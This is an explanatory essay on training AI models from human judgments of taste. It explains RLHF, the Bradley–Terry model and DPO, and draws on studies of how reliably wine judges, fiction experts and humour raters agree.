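# Aligning AI models in matters of taste when expert judges are unreliable

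## Training models on judgments of taste

Aligning an AI model in matters of taste means training it to write, draw or compose in ways that people judge to be good. Nobody can write down a formula for a good poem, so developers rely on people's verdicts. They show someone two poems, ask which is better, and adjust the model towards the kind of poem people prefer. This works only to the extent that the verdicts reflect quality, which is doubtful in matters of taste even when the judges are experts. *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition* (Hodgson, 2008) found that some judges gave the same wine, poured from the same bottle, anything from a bronze medal to a gold within one flight (the series of glasses that a panel tastes at a sitting).

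Developers can train a model on conflicting verdicts from wine judges, but how good the model is depends a lot on why the verdicts conflict. A judge who scores the same wine differently from one glass to the next spoils the data in a different way from a panel of consistent judges with different tastes. If every judge on a panel overrates sweet wine, their verdicts don't conflict, so the data look excellent despite the bias.

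### From comparisons to a trained model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps.

1. The developer takes a language model that has learned to predict text and trains it on examples of requests and answers, until it responds to a request instead of merely continuing it.
2. People look at a request with two responses and pick the better one. The developer fits a second model, the reward model, to many thousands of these choices. Usually this is a language model with a small extra layer that turns a whole response into a single number, its score.
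3. The language model generates many responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model's parameters so that high-scoring responses become more likely.

Developers usually add a penalty in the last step for drifting too far from the starting model, because the score only approximates people's approval. With enough optimisation, a model can end up producing text that scores well but that nobody likes.

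No person judges the responses during that last step. Human taste reaches the language model only through the reward model, which learns it only from a list of which response won each comparison. That list contains little information about people's preferences. Lambert notes that some early projects let people mark the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale, then reduced each rating to a win or loss before fitting the reward model. A win also doesn't mean that the response was good, since both may have been poor.

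To get from wins and losses to scores, the developer needs an assumption about how scores produce choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives the chance that one item beats another from the difference between their scores:

P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_a − r_b)))

Here r_a and r_b are the scores of items a and b. Say poem a has a score of 2 and poem b a score of 1. The gap is 1, the formula gives 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73, and so a should win about 73 comparisons in every hundred. (Only the gap matters. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same 73.)

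Fitting means searching for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. The developer computes the probability that the current scores give each recorded choice, takes its negative logarithm, and adjusts the scores to lower the average of these values. With the two poems above, the value is 0.31 for a recorded win by a and 1.31 for a recorded win by b, so an upset changes the scores more than an expected result does. Now suppose that people compare this pair ten times and a wins seven. If the developer fits the scores to these comparisons alone, the gap between them becomes ln(7/3), about 0.85, where the predicted win rate for a is exactly seven in ten. The procedure still works when verdicts contradict each other, but the gap is smaller than it would have been if a had won more often.

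The formula came into statistics partly through food tasting. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, traces his interest to sensory testing, where there is no natural measuring scale and tasters do better with few samples at a time because the tongue tires quickly. (He credits the mathematician Zermelo with proposing the same model first, in 1929, for chess.) Bradley (1953), in *Some Statistical Methods in Taste Testing and Quality Evaluation*, pointed out that panel members also use numerical scales differently, with one spreading marks over the whole range and another keeping to a small part of it. In a paired comparison, judges only have to put two samples in order. That seems as good a reason to use pairs for poems as for food.

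The Bradley–Terry model is convenient but restrictive, because it gives each item only one number. A hundred poems make 4,950 pairs, and each pair could have its own win rate, but the model places the poems on a single line and describes all the pairs with 99 free numbers. The gaps along this line add up, so if a beats b 73% of the time and b beats c 73% of the time, the model predicts that a beats c 88% of the time, whether or not real readers behave that way.

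It is also a single line for everybody. Bradley repeats an example from the 1952 paper in which he and Terry set out the model. Two tasters compared roast pork from pigs raised on three diets. Scores fitted to one taster's choices give the first diet a 10% chance of beating the second, while the other taster's choices give it 64%. Fitting scores to both tasters' choices together gives 37%, which describes neither taster. The pooled data show hardly any preference among the diets, although the tasters disagreed strongly about them. A reward model fitted to the pooled choices of hundreds of people, with no record of who chose what, has the same weakness.

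Many developers now skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the judged pairs. DPO raises the probability of the winning response relative to the losing one, with both probabilities measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. It still uses the Bradley–Terry formula, but the score of a response is now β × log(π/π_ref), where π is the probability that the model in training gives the response, π_ref is the probability that the frozen copy gives it, and β sets how closely the new model must stay to the frozen copy. DPO still relies on the same judges' verdicts, including any errors in them.

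### Where no answer key exists

A lot of training doesn't rely on anyone's opinion. The sum of the prime numbers below 20 is 77, and a short program can check whether a model's answer matches. A program can also test a model's Fibonacci function against known values. In such cases, Lambert explains, developers can replace the reward model with a checking function that returns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a person carelessly marked 75 as correct, someone else could catch the mistake by adding the primes again.

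Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish, printed both results, and asked his readers which was better and how they would tell. No program can settle which poem is better. Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) observe a similar problem with fiction in *LitBench*, since two authors can answer one prompt with different and equally valid stories. They still fitted Bradley–Terry reward models to 43,827 pairs of stories from a Reddit writing forum, counting the story with more upvotes as the better one.

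Poetry, fiction, wine, illustration and music are taste domains, fields in which people's appreciation determines quality and there is no independent way to check the right answer. A single request can combine matters of taste with requirements that can be checked. If someone asks for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g, a program can check the first letters, but people have to judge whether the poem is worth reading.

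The lack of known correct answers in matters of taste is as much a problem for evaluating judges as for evaluating models. A developer can test people who mark arithmetic by including sums with known answers, but can compare a verdict of taste only with other verdicts, either from the same judge at another time or from another judge. The first comparison measures consistency and the second measures agreement, but neither quite measures how good the judge's taste is.

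### Reliability, consensus and validity

Reliability is how closely a judge repeats their own earlier judgment of the same item. Consensus is how closely different judges agree about the same item. Validity is whether a judgment measures the quality that the person collecting it wants to measure.

It is easy to find judges who are reliable but disagree with each other. For example, one taster might always pick the sweeter of two ciders while another always picks the drier. Bradley did not always require judges to agree on panels that only have to detect whether two products differ, but did require each judge to show that they could repeat their judgments.

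A panel can also have both reliability and consensus and still lack validity. For example, readers who are supposed to choose the better-told story might all choose the longer one every time. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) describe a less obvious case in *Position*. A labeller who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" may give consistent ratings for months, but they measure the wrong thing if the developer meant "emotionally supportive". The paper also questions whether the people labelling training data always have a real preference to report.

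Consensus among unreliable judges is nearly impossible. If their verdicts are random and independent, they will agree only by chance. The exception is when something shifts all their judgments together. Suppose a panel tastes the same wine on two days, right after a very sour one on Monday and right after a very good one on Tuesday. The judges might agree perfectly on each day, yet all reverse their verdict from Monday to Tuesday.

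Validity requires some reliability, because a verdict that is pure chance measures nothing. The average of many unreliable verdicts from one judge may still be a good measure, even when a single verdict is not. Whether validity also requires consensus depends on what the verdicts are meant to measure. Tasters who report their own enjoyment can all disagree and all be right, but if they are meant to measure one quality that is the same for everyone, at most one of two judges who disagree can be right.

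Research on judges often uses correlation, which measures, on a scale from −1 to 1, how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. Correlation ignores overall level, so if one judge always gives five points less than another, their scores still correlate perfectly.

Kappa measures how often two sets of verdicts match, corrected for chance. It subtracts the match rate expected by chance from the actual match rate, then divides the result by one minus the chance rate. If the verdicts match on 70% of items and chance would give 50%, kappa is 0.4. A weighted version penalizes small disagreements less than large ones. *How Expert are “Expert” Wine Judges?* (Hodgson, 2009) suggested a weighted kappa of 0.7 as the mark of an expert.

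Correlations also show how much unreliability limits validity. Suppose a judge scores the same wines twice, with independent errors of about equal size, and the two sets of scores correlate at 0.49. Then the scores from one occasion cannot be expected to correlate above 0.7, the square root of 0.49, with any fixed quality of the wines, however it is defined. If two such judges' errors are also independent of each other, their scores cannot be expected to correlate above 0.49.

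### Four parts of a judgment

It helps to think of a judge's score as a sum:

score = shared taste + shared bias + private taste + occasion noise

Shared taste is the preferences that judges have in common. Shared bias is an error that pushes many judges in the same direction, so averaging their scores does not remove it. Private taste is a stable preference that one judge has and the others do not. Occasion noise is random variation in one judge's verdicts on the same item.

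Suppose judges in general would give a wine 88 points. It is served after a thin, sour wine that makes it taste better by comparison, so everyone on the panel adds 2 points. One judge dislikes oak and takes off 3. She also happens to be 1 point generous on this sip, so she writes down 88. Later in the flight she is served the same wine after another sour one, and has no way of recognising it. The wine's general score, the effect of the sour wine and her deduction for oak are unchanged, but this time she is 4 points harsh and writes down 83.

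Researchers call that second glass a blind replicate, and it exposes occasion noise because the other parts of the score don't change. To measure private taste, they need several judges who each taste the wine enough times to average out the noise. Any stable differences that remain between the judges are private taste. Shared taste and shared bias are harder to separate, because both are the same for every judge who tastes the wine under these conditions. A thousand judges could each taste it a thousand times and settle on a precise average of 90 without discovering that 2 of those points came from the sour wine. To detect the bias, researchers have to change something that shouldn't affect the scores, such as the order of the glasses or the price on the card, and see whether the scores change.

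Developers have to decide which factors ought to make no difference to a judgment of taste, because there is no answer key to consult. Someone who enjoys a wine more because they know it was expensive really does enjoy it more. Whether a model that recommends wine should also rate a wine higher for being expensive depends on what its developer wants the scores to measure, which is again a question of validity.

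The four parts also affect a reward model differently. With enough judges in the pool, occasion noise and private taste both produce upsets, or verdicts against the favourite, which shrink the gaps between scores. A developer can't tell from the win rates alone which of the two is responsible. If a poem loses 27 comparisons in a hundred, the cause may be wavering readers or a steady minority who prefer the other poem. Shared bias becomes part of the scores. If every reader leans towards longer stories, longer stories get higher scores, and the verdicts may well look more consistent than they would have without the bias.

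## What repeated samples show about wine judges

Robert Hodgson taught oceanography and statistics in California and owned a small winery. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Findings of wine contest study hard for critics to swallow*, he began studying competitions because his wines won at some events and got nothing at others. The judges, the bottles and the rival wines all change between events, so any of them could have caused the difference. To find out how much of the difference came from the judges, he needed the same judge to taste the same wine more than once without knowing it.

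### One bottle, three glasses

From 2005 to 2008, the California State Fair's wine competition included blind replicates in its ordinary flights. Between 65 and 70 judges took part each year, in panels of four. Each flight had about 30 wines, some of which were served three times from the same bottle. Each judge wrote down a score between 80 and 100 before the panel discussed the wine. Hodgson used only these initial scores, since a judge who hears three colleagues praise a wine may well raise the score.

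Because the three glasses were poured from one bottle, a judge's scores can't have differed because one bottle was sound and another corked. Bodington (2023), in *Stochastic error and biases remain in blind wine ratings*, points out that scores for replicates can still differ because of the previous wine, a tired palate, the temperature or the time a glass has stood open. Hodgson's figures include these effects, so they measure how much a judge's scores vary under the conditions of a real competition, which is also what matters to anyone who wants to use the scores.

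An invented judge with three wines in triplicate shows how the measures work.

| Wine | First glass | Second glass | Third glass | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84 | 88 | 86 | 86 | 4 |
| B | 90 | 94 | 86 | 90 | 8 |
| C | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 0 |

The range is the highest score minus the lowest, and this judge's median range is 4 points. The standard deviation uses all three scores. Its square, the variance, is 4 for wine A, 16 for wine B and 0 for wine C. Averaging the three variances and taking the square root gives a pooled standard deviation of about 2.6 points.

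For the real judges, Hodgson found a median range of 4 points, a fifth of the 80-to-100 scale, and a pooled standard deviation of 3.6. If every triplicate came from a normal distribution with that standard deviation, the median range would be nearly 6 points. So the typical triplicate was tighter than the pooled figure suggests, and a minority with widely scattered scores pulled that figure up.

About a tenth of the judges scored repeated samples of the same wine within a single medal group. Another tenth gave the same wine scores that ranged from bronze to gold or wider. The other four-fifths fell in between.

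Some later accounts also misreport Hodgson's finding that judges gave all three glasses exactly the same *score* about 18% of the time. They give 18% as the share of cases in which judges awarded the same *medal*, which is much easier to do because each medal covers several scores.

Perhaps the most awkward result for competition organisers is that a judge who was consistent in 2006 was no more likely than anyone else to be consistent in 2007. Hodgson correlated returning judges' consistency in one year with their consistency in the next, and got −0.01.

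This is weaker evidence than it seems that all judges are equally unreliable, because a few triplicates give only a rough estimate of a judge's consistency. Even with four triplicates per judge, the estimated variance would typically be off by about half through chance alone, which could hide real differences between judges. But the evidence does undermine the idea that the best tenth were a fixed group of experts. Some of them were probably just lucky that year, and an organiser who invited back only those judges would have gained little.

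### What the panels were responding to

The spread of a judge's scores within a triplicate doesn't show whether the judge can tell wines apart. The invented judge above gave wine B scores that differed by 8 points, yet clearly preferred it to wine C. Analysis of variance measures how well a judge distinguishes wines by comparing the differences between scores for different wines with the differences between scores for glasses of the same wine.

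If this judge could not tell the three wines apart, their average scores would still differ a little because of noise. The variance of those averages, multiplied by three because each one covers three glasses, should then be close to the variance within the triplicates. Here the multiplied variance is 76 and the variance within the triplicates is 6.7, a ratio of about 11. With this few scores, noise alone would give a ratio above 5.1 only one time in twenty, so the judge is erratic but does respond to the wine.

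With a whole panel, repeated samples can separate four sources of variation in scores. Scores can differ because the wines differ, because one judge is harsher than another on everything, because particular judges like particular wines, or because the same judge scores the same wine differently from glass to glass. The third source is called the interaction between judge and wine, and it corresponds to private taste. The fourth is occasion noise.

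Hodgson ran the analysis on 65 panels. In 30 of them, the wine was the only statistically significant factor. He concluded that only about half of the panels based their awards solely on wine quality.

The 35 panels that failed Hodgson's test were not necessarily guessing. The judges on a panel could all rank the wines in the same order, with one judge always scoring 4 points lower than the rest. That judge's harshness would make "judge" a significant factor and exclude the panel from Hodgson's 30, even though its average scores put the wines in the right order. (The harshness would still matter when the organisers compared that panel's wines with another panel's, or with a fixed score for gold.) A panel can also fail because the repeated wines happened to be about equally good, so there was no difference for the judges to detect. The 35 panels therefore failed for a mixture of reasons, and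 we can't tell from the count how many of them had bad judges.

Hodgson could separate private taste from occasion noise only because the judges scored repeated samples of the same wine. Developers who collect one verdict per reader on each pair of poems could separate the two by showing some readers the same pair again.

### Winemakers under examination

Critics of Hodgson's work have questioned the judges' expertise. Tim Atkin, a co-chair of the International Wine Challenge in Britain, asked whether the "experts" were experienced professionals or sommeliers with a couple of weeks' experience in a steakhouse (The Joseph Report, *The Today Programme feature*, 2013). The question is fair for one Californian competition, but a larger Australian study had already tested people with strong credentials.

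*Evaluation of the consistency of wine quality assessments from expert wine tasters* (Gawel and Godden, 2008) used scores from 571 tasters over 15 years. Three-quarters of them were winemakers, and most of the others were wine traders or researchers. All had enrolled in an advanced assessment course at the Australian Wine Research Institute (AWRI). They scored wines for overall quality on a 20-point scale, and they tasted some wines twice, days apart, with the duplicates hidden in large flights. The tasters knew that somebody was checking their performance but not which wines would be repeated.

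The correlation between a taster's first and second scores averaged 0.45 for red wines and 0.35 for whites. About two-thirds of the tasters showed statistically significant reliability on reds, but only half did on whites. The expected correlation between a taster's scores and any fixed quality of the wines can't exceed the square root of the taster's reliability, which is 0.67 for a reliability of 0.45 and 0.59 for 0.35. Performance did not change systematically over the 15 years. AWRI (2008) also stresses that individual tasters varied widely, so the averages describe few of them well.

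Gawel and Godden suspected that tasters scored reds more consistently because they could see the colour. Deeper colour tends to go with stronger flavour and other qualities that people like in a red wine, and a judge can assess it by eye the same way every time. That would make the scores more repeatable even if the darker wine wasn't better, in which case part of the extra reliability would be shared bias.

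Correlation ignores a uniform shift in a taster's scores, so Gawel and Godden also measured how much a taster's repeated scores for the same wine differed. Someone who gives every wine 15 out of 20 would look perfectly consistent on that measure, so they also checked whether tasters distinguished between wines. Most of the consistent tasters did spread their scores out, so their consistency didn't come from giving every wine a similar score.

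In *Observations on Wine Judging* (2019), Pucilowski, the State Fair's chief judge, complains about judges who give only bronzes and silvers. Because these medals fall between no award and gold, such a judge is always close to the other judges' verdicts and can easily move up or down to agree with them. He considers this a mark of a poor judge, but it is also a good way to pass a test that measures only how far apart a judge's repeated scores are. Hodgson later rated judges with weighted kappa, and fewer than 30% of the judges in either the Californian or the Australian study reached 0.7, his threshold for an expert.

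The scores are still not random. Bodington analysed ratings of blind replicates in 2017 and found that a judge's scores for the same wine were closer together than expected by chance. How much closer depended on the judge, the tasting procedure and how far the replicate differed from the other wines in the flight. In data from the 2019 State Fair, Bodington found that correlations between two judges' scores for the same wines were mostly between 0.3 and 0.7.

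That last range is surprisingly high compared with the Australian figures, where tasters' two scores for the same wine correlated at only 0.45 or less. Small numbers of wines, or a different mix of good and bad ones, may explain some of the gap. But judges on one panel also taste from the same bottle at about the same time, probably with the taste of much the same wine still in their mouths, while the Australian tasters had days between their two glasses. Anything about the occasion that pushes a whole panel in one direction increases the agreement between its members, but not their agreement with their own scores a week later.

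### Thirteen competitions, one wine

Consumers usually see only the medal on the bottle, not the judge's score. Hodgson (2009), in *An Analysis of the Concordance Among 13 U.S. Wine Competitions*, asked whether a medal from one competition predicts a medal from another. He used 2003 results that a newsletter for enthusiasts had collected for more than 4,000 wines.

The correlation between the awards of two competitions averaged 0.11. Of the 2,440 wines entered in more than three competitions, 1,142 won at least one gold medal, and 957 of those (84%) won no award in at least one other competition.

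Noise in individual judges doesn't seem enough to explain a correlation as low as 0.11. If pairs of judges correlate at about 0.5 and their errors are independent, the average scores of two four-judge panels should correlate at about 0.8. Something else must differ between competitions. Medals are cruder than scores, different competitions open different bottles, and panels may have their own preferences. As the comparison with Australia suggested, some of the agreement within a panel may also be specific to the occasion and not carry over to the next competition.

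The 84% is weaker evidence than it looks, because a wine that enters more competitions has more chances to fail at one of them. Hodgson told the Los Angeles Times that among wines that entered five competitions and won at least one gold, about 75% got nothing from at least one of the others. Suppose each of these wines had an independent 71% chance of winning something at each of the other four. About 25% would win something at all four (0.71⁴ ≈ 0.25), and the other 75% would get nothing from at least one. Whether 71% is a good record depends on how often wines without a gold won something, and Hodgson's figure doesn't include those wines.

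### Is it chance alone?

Hodgson had a better argument, based on counting gold medals. If competitions agree about which wines are excellent, those wines should win gold repeatedly. Hodgson found that the number of wines with two, three or four golds was about what you would expect from the overall gold rate if each gold were an independent draw.

His own wording varies in strength. Goode (2009), in *Are wine competitions reliable?*, quotes his conclusion that chance alone can statistically explain the likelihood of a gold, while the abstract of the quoted paper says that chance "greatly" influences the medals. The abstract's version is safer, because data compatible with pure chance can also be compatible with a fair amount of agreement.

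A count of wines with several gold medals can miss a modest amount of agreement between competitions. Suppose 2,440 wines each enter five competitions, and every competition gives gold to 10% of its entries. By chance alone, about 199 wines would win two or more golds, and that number would commonly vary by 13 or 14 in either direction. If half of the wines were better and had a 13% chance of gold at each competition, against 7% for the rest, the expected number would rise only to about 209. The count would probably miss this difference, even though the better wines were nearly twice as likely to win each time. A larger difference would show. With chances of 18% and 2%, about 276 wines would win at least two golds, far too many to attribute to luck. Hodgson's result is therefore strong evidence against the belief that gold medals identify a group of wines that competitions agree are the best,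 but it doesn't rule out a modest advantage for better wine.

Robert Small, who chaired the Los Angeles County Fair's contest, told the Los Angeles Times that the conclusion was "hogwash" and that his contest selected people skilled at judging quality. The wine blogger Joe Roberts told the newspaper that a gold from a well-run contest means something but looks random when pooled with medals from badly run ones. Roberts has a point, since a few pairs of competitions could agree much better than the average correlation of 0.11 suggests. A contest with reliable judges and unusual preferences would also look random, because comparing competitions measures consensus, not reliability. Measuring one contest's reliability requires sending it the same wine twice.

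Charles Metcalfe, another co-chairman of the International Wine Challenge, defended the competition in the comments under Goode's article. He wrote that its panels discuss every wine before scoring it, flights never exceed 15 wines, and a medal winner has been through at least three tastings. Goode, who chaired a panel there, expected that Hodgson's findings would not apply to it. Smaller flights and extra tastings probably help, but Metcalfe gave no results from repeated samples. A reader of the article suggested checking this by entering the same wine two or three times and comparing the rankings.

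Competitions with different rules can also give different medals to a wine that their judges score identically. De Nicolò and Dubois (2025), in *Quality Certification under Uncertainty*, list the score bands of five large international competitions. A wine with 90 points gets gold at three of them and silver at the other two. Two of the five give medals to about 30% of entries, and the other three to more than 70%. These differences explain some of the conflicting medals, but not why golds at different competitions would be independent, because a wine that two panels both scored 96 would win gold under either set of rules.

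De Nicolò and Dubois also analyzed scores from the 2022 Citadelles du Vin, a competition in France where 27 juries of five judges tasted 464 wines. They first adjusted for differences in how judges use the scale, such as how generous or severe they are, by subtracting each judge's average from that judge's scores and dividing the results by the judge's standard deviation.

They then rescaled the juries' averages to the competition as a whole and again gave medals to the top quarter. Of the 31 white wines that had won on the raw scores, 8 lost their medals, as did about a third of the 77 red winners.

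The new medals may not be the correct ones. Jury averages for red wines ranged from 81 to 91 points, a gap wider than a whole medal band in most competitions. Rescaling treats that gap as a difference in severity, but the jury that averaged 91 may have tasted better wines, in which case rescaling unfairly lowers their scores. Serving a few identical wines to every jury would show which explanation is right. Without them, the exercise shows only that many medals depend on whether scores are rescaled.

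De Nicolò and Dubois calculated from the rescaled scores that, within each jury, two average scores had to differ by about 2 points for the difference to be statistically significant at the 5% level. A wine with an average of 91 is therefore not demonstrably better than one with 89.5, although they would get different medals if the cut-off were 90.

Hildegarde Heymann, a sensory scientist at the University of California, Davis, was not surprised by the randomness of gold medals. She told the Los Angeles Times that the judges lack the training in sensory perception needed for repeatable evaluations, and she compared the competitions to beauty contests. Her explanation leaves open how well a trained panel could do.

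### Why judges agree about bad wine

At the State Fair, judges were more consistent about wines they disliked than about wines they liked. The simplest explanation is that a badly flawed wine is much worse than the others and so is easy to identify. Any panel would rank a glass of pure vinegar last, and Bodington's "vinegar axiom" holds that even judges with little skill can pick out a badly flawed wine and so agree with skilled judges about it.

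Noise in a judge's scores causes far fewer wrong rankings when the difference in quality between two wines is large. Suppose a judge's scores vary with a standard deviation of 3.6, the figure from the State Fair. If two good wines really differ by 2 points, the judge will score the better one higher about 65% of the time. If two wines differ by 15 points, the same judge will score the better one higher over 99% of the time.

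Bad wines do seem to lie further from the average than good ones. Among the white wines at the Citadelles du Vin, the average score was 87, the best wine got 94 and the worst got 72. Red wine scores were skewed the same way. One serious fault can ruin an otherwise fine wine, whereas a very good wine needs many qualities at once, and people weigh those qualities differently. One judge may want power where another wants delicacy. So personal taste probably matters more among the best wines, where it also has smaller differences between wines to outweigh.

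Part of the effect may come from the scale, however. Scores at the State Fair couldn't go below 80, so a judge who thought a wine deserved 72 the first time and 78 the second would have to write 80 both times, and would look consistent. Wine C in the invented example might have received its three scores of 80 this way. Three identical high scores are less likely to occur by accident, because the judge could have scored the wine either higher or lower.

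Some of these comparisons are therefore much more trustworthy than others as training data. Choosing between a competent poem and a botched one is like rejecting the glass of vinegar, so judges should be consistent. If taste in poems behaves like taste in wine, judges will often reverse their choice between two fine poems on a second reading, yet a model needs those comparisons to get from competent to excellent.

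Even judgments about faults can be wrong. AWRI describes a condition called "cellar palate", in which winemakers grow so used to the wines they taste every day that they stop noticing their faults. Someone used to low levels of "Brett", an off-flavour, will miss it in a wine where an outsider notices it at once. A panel made up entirely of winemakers with cellar palate could agree on a good score for the faulty wine, and do so again when it was served as a blind replicate.

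## How far experts agree in other fields

Wine judges may be unusually unreliable experts. To test this, *Reliability and Consensus of Experienced Wine Judges* (Ashton, 2012) compared average correlations from published studies of wine judges with averages from studies of professionals in other fields.

| Field | Reliability | Consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Meteorology | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Clinical psychology | 0.70 | 0.37 |
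| Wine | 0.50 | 0.34 |

Wine judges agree with each other almost as well as clinical psychologists do, but they are much worse at agreeing with themselves.

People in all three fields agree with themselves more than with their colleagues, because the same habits affect both of a person's judgments. A psychologist who treats insomnia as a sign of severe depression will do so both times she reads a file, so she will agree with herself but disagree with a colleague who gives insomnia little weight. The gap between reliability and consensus is 0.33 in clinical psychology but 0.16 in both wine judging and meteorology. Taken at face value, these gaps mean that stable differences of opinion are a bigger problem for psychologists than for wine judges, whose main problem is noise.

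These figures can mislead, partly because a correlation depends on how much the items differ. Suppose a judge's errors have a standard deviation of 3 points, and the quality of the wines varies by about as much. If she scores the same wines twice, her two sets of scores will correlate at about 0.5. With wines that vary twice as much, the correlation rises to 0.8, although she is no better at judging. Weather forecasters may do well partly because the conditions they judge differ more than decent wines do.

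The tests of reliability also differ between fields. A researcher can show a forecaster the same chart twice, but can't serve a wine twice under exactly the same conditions. Someone who rereads a case file soon afterwards may remember their first verdict, which is hard to do with an unmarked glass in a flight of 30. Forecasters can also correct their mistakes because they find out the next day whether it rained, while wine judges are never told what score a wine should have received.

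Psychologists have professional training and still agree with each other about as poorly as wine judges do, so wine looks less unusual. The comparison doesn't establish that wine judges are less skilled than psychologists.

### Fourteen questions about a short story

Fiction is closer to what developers want models to produce. For *Art or Artifice?* (2024), Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues recruited ten experts to judge 48 short stories. The experts were four university teachers of creative writing, two literary agents and four writers with a master's degree in fine arts. Twelve of the stories had been published in the New Yorker, by authors including Haruki Murakami and Annie Ernaux. The other 36 came from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3, all language models from 2023 or earlier. Each model wrote a counterpart to every New Yorker story, of similar length, from a one-sentence summary of the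 plot.

Three experts read each group of four stories in shuffled order, without knowing who or what had written them. For every story they answered 14 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the ending felt earned, and gave their reasons. A separate group of eight writers and teachers had suggested the criteria.

Kappa averaged 0.41 over the 14 tests, which people usually call moderate agreement. But the stories differed widely in quality. The New Yorker stories passed 85% of the tests, against 9% for GPT-3.5, 28% for GPT-4 and 30% for Claude. Experts who could tell the published stories from the models' stories, but could not judge finer differences, would still have agreed a good deal.

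The pass rates can be used to estimate how much of the experts' agreement comes from differences between sources. On the question about subtext, New Yorker stories passed 89% of the time and the three models' stories passed 3%, 11% and 6% of the time. If each expert had passed stories at random, at the rate for each story's source, the expected kappa would be the variance of the four pass rates divided by p(1 − p), where p is their average. That gives 0.128/0.198, or 0.65, compared with the experts' actual kappa of 0.66.

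| Question about the story | Experts' kappa | Kappa if only the source mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning below the surface | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Original theme | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| Ending that feels earned | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Convincing range of perspectives | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| Original form | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Freedom from clichés | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Pacing | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Surprising but fitting turns | 0.39 | 0.40 |
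| Sophisticated literary devices | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Setting that appeals to the senses | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Balance of inner life and action | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Suitably complex characters | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| Parts that form a satisfying whole | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Balance of scene and summary | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| Average | 0.41 | 0.40 |

The averages in the two columns are almost the same. The experts agreed that the New Yorker stories were better, ranking them first 89% of the time, but there is little sign that they agreed about which New Yorker story had the best pacing or which GPT-4 story had the most clichés. Originality of theme is the main exception.

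This estimate may slightly understate how much the experts agree. A strict reader and a lenient one can rank stories identically and still give different yes-or-no answers, which lowers kappa. The pass rates also come from only 36 verdicts per source on each question.

Chakrabarty and colleagues found higher agreement when they counted how many of the 14 tests each story passed. Two experts' counts correlated at 0.69, so they recommend having one expert apply the whole set. Counting probably helps because some of the noise in single answers cancels out. But the large gap in quality between the New Yorker stories and the models' stories also raises the correlation, since experts can easily agree on which are better. Developers comparing two good stories can't assume that experts would agree nearly as well.

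The experts also judged each story only once, so their answers don't separate private taste from occasion noise.

### Recognising a joke and finding it funny

*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) collects human agreement figures for hundreds of criteria in writing, humour, argument and peer review. It mainly studies how well one language model can explain a concept to another. In its test, one model labels texts according to a criterion, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise, and a second model writes down the rule it infers from the labelled texts. The researchers then label new texts once with the original criterion and once with the inferred rule, and measure how well the labels match.

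They tested 14 models of different sizes on 1,270 criteria. For 321 criteria, the match was already about as good as for mechanical rules like "contains a question mark". For another 884, it was still improving with more capable models. For the last 65, it levelled off below that standard, and even GPT-5.6, which is far more capable than any of the 14, did not reach it. These 65 criteria often involve the identity of the writer or the audience, such as a comedian's persona or a community's in-jokes.

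Spangher and colleagues searched for published studies of human agreement on these 65 criteria and found them for 37. For 28 of those 37, agreement was at least moderate, meaning a coefficient of 0.40 or more. Of the other criteria, 679 had a relevant study, and agreement reached that level for only 47% of them. They conclude that the limits they found apply to the models they tested, and that people may not share them.

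The 47% share with at least moderate agreement is uncertain, partly because it depends heavily on one study. *Art or Artifice?* supplies 131 of the paper's 357 cases of low agreement, and leaving it out would raise the share to about 55%. The paper's text also gives the kappas for all fourteen tests in that study as 0.27 to 0.39, but only eight are in that range, and the other six run from 0.40 to 0.66. The paper's tables list those six as moderate, so this error doesn't affect the count. Most of the matches between criteria and studies are also loose. For example, a criterion about the structure of a joke may get its figure from a study of how funny people found whole jokes.

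The individual figures are more useful than the totals because agreement depends heavily on whether people have to recognise something or judge how good it is. The table gives either kappa or Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure that also corrects for chance. All the figures come from Spangher and colleagues.

| Field | Recognising something | Agreement | Judging quality | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
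| Humour | Absurd humour in a television scene | 0.82 | How funny a short text is | 0.12 |
| Fiction | An unreliable narrator | 0.71–0.75 | Whether a story forms a satisfying whole | 0.27 |
| Argument | The main claim of an essay | 0.88 | How good the argument in a public comment is | 0.14–0.20 |
| Research papers | The purpose of a citation | 0.72 | Reviewers' verdicts on a manuscript | 0.17 |

Each pair compares different studies with different judges. Most of the high figures come from trained coders who worked from a fixed list of definitions, so training explains some of the contrast. But agreement also varies within a single study. In Meaney and colleagues (2021), twenty people rated each of 10,000 short texts. They agreed more on how offensive the texts were (alpha = 0.52) than on how funny they were (alpha = 0.12).

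Expertise doesn't reliably produce agreement. Three comedians who rated the originality of 240 jokes reached a kappa of only 0.19. Readers with a master's degree in fine arts agreed much more than lay readers on which of two prose excerpts was better, with kappas of 0.41 to 0.67 against 0.08 to 0.26. But the excerpts included both AI and human writing, so the trained readers may have agreed partly because they could recognize the AI writing.

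Peer review is perhaps the most uncomfortable case, because reviewers are experts and some of their mistakes can be checked. Spangher and colleagues cite a 1998 experiment in which Baxt and colleagues sent 203 reviewers a fictitious manuscript with deliberate errors, and 68% failed to notice that the results didn't support the conclusions. If two such reviewers work independently, both will miss the problem about 46% of the time and both will catch it about 10% of the time, so when they agree on this point, they are probably wrong.

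### The same pictures a week later

Few of these studies had people judge the same thing twice. Studies of visual beauty have done this more often, but usually with ordinary viewers instead of experts.

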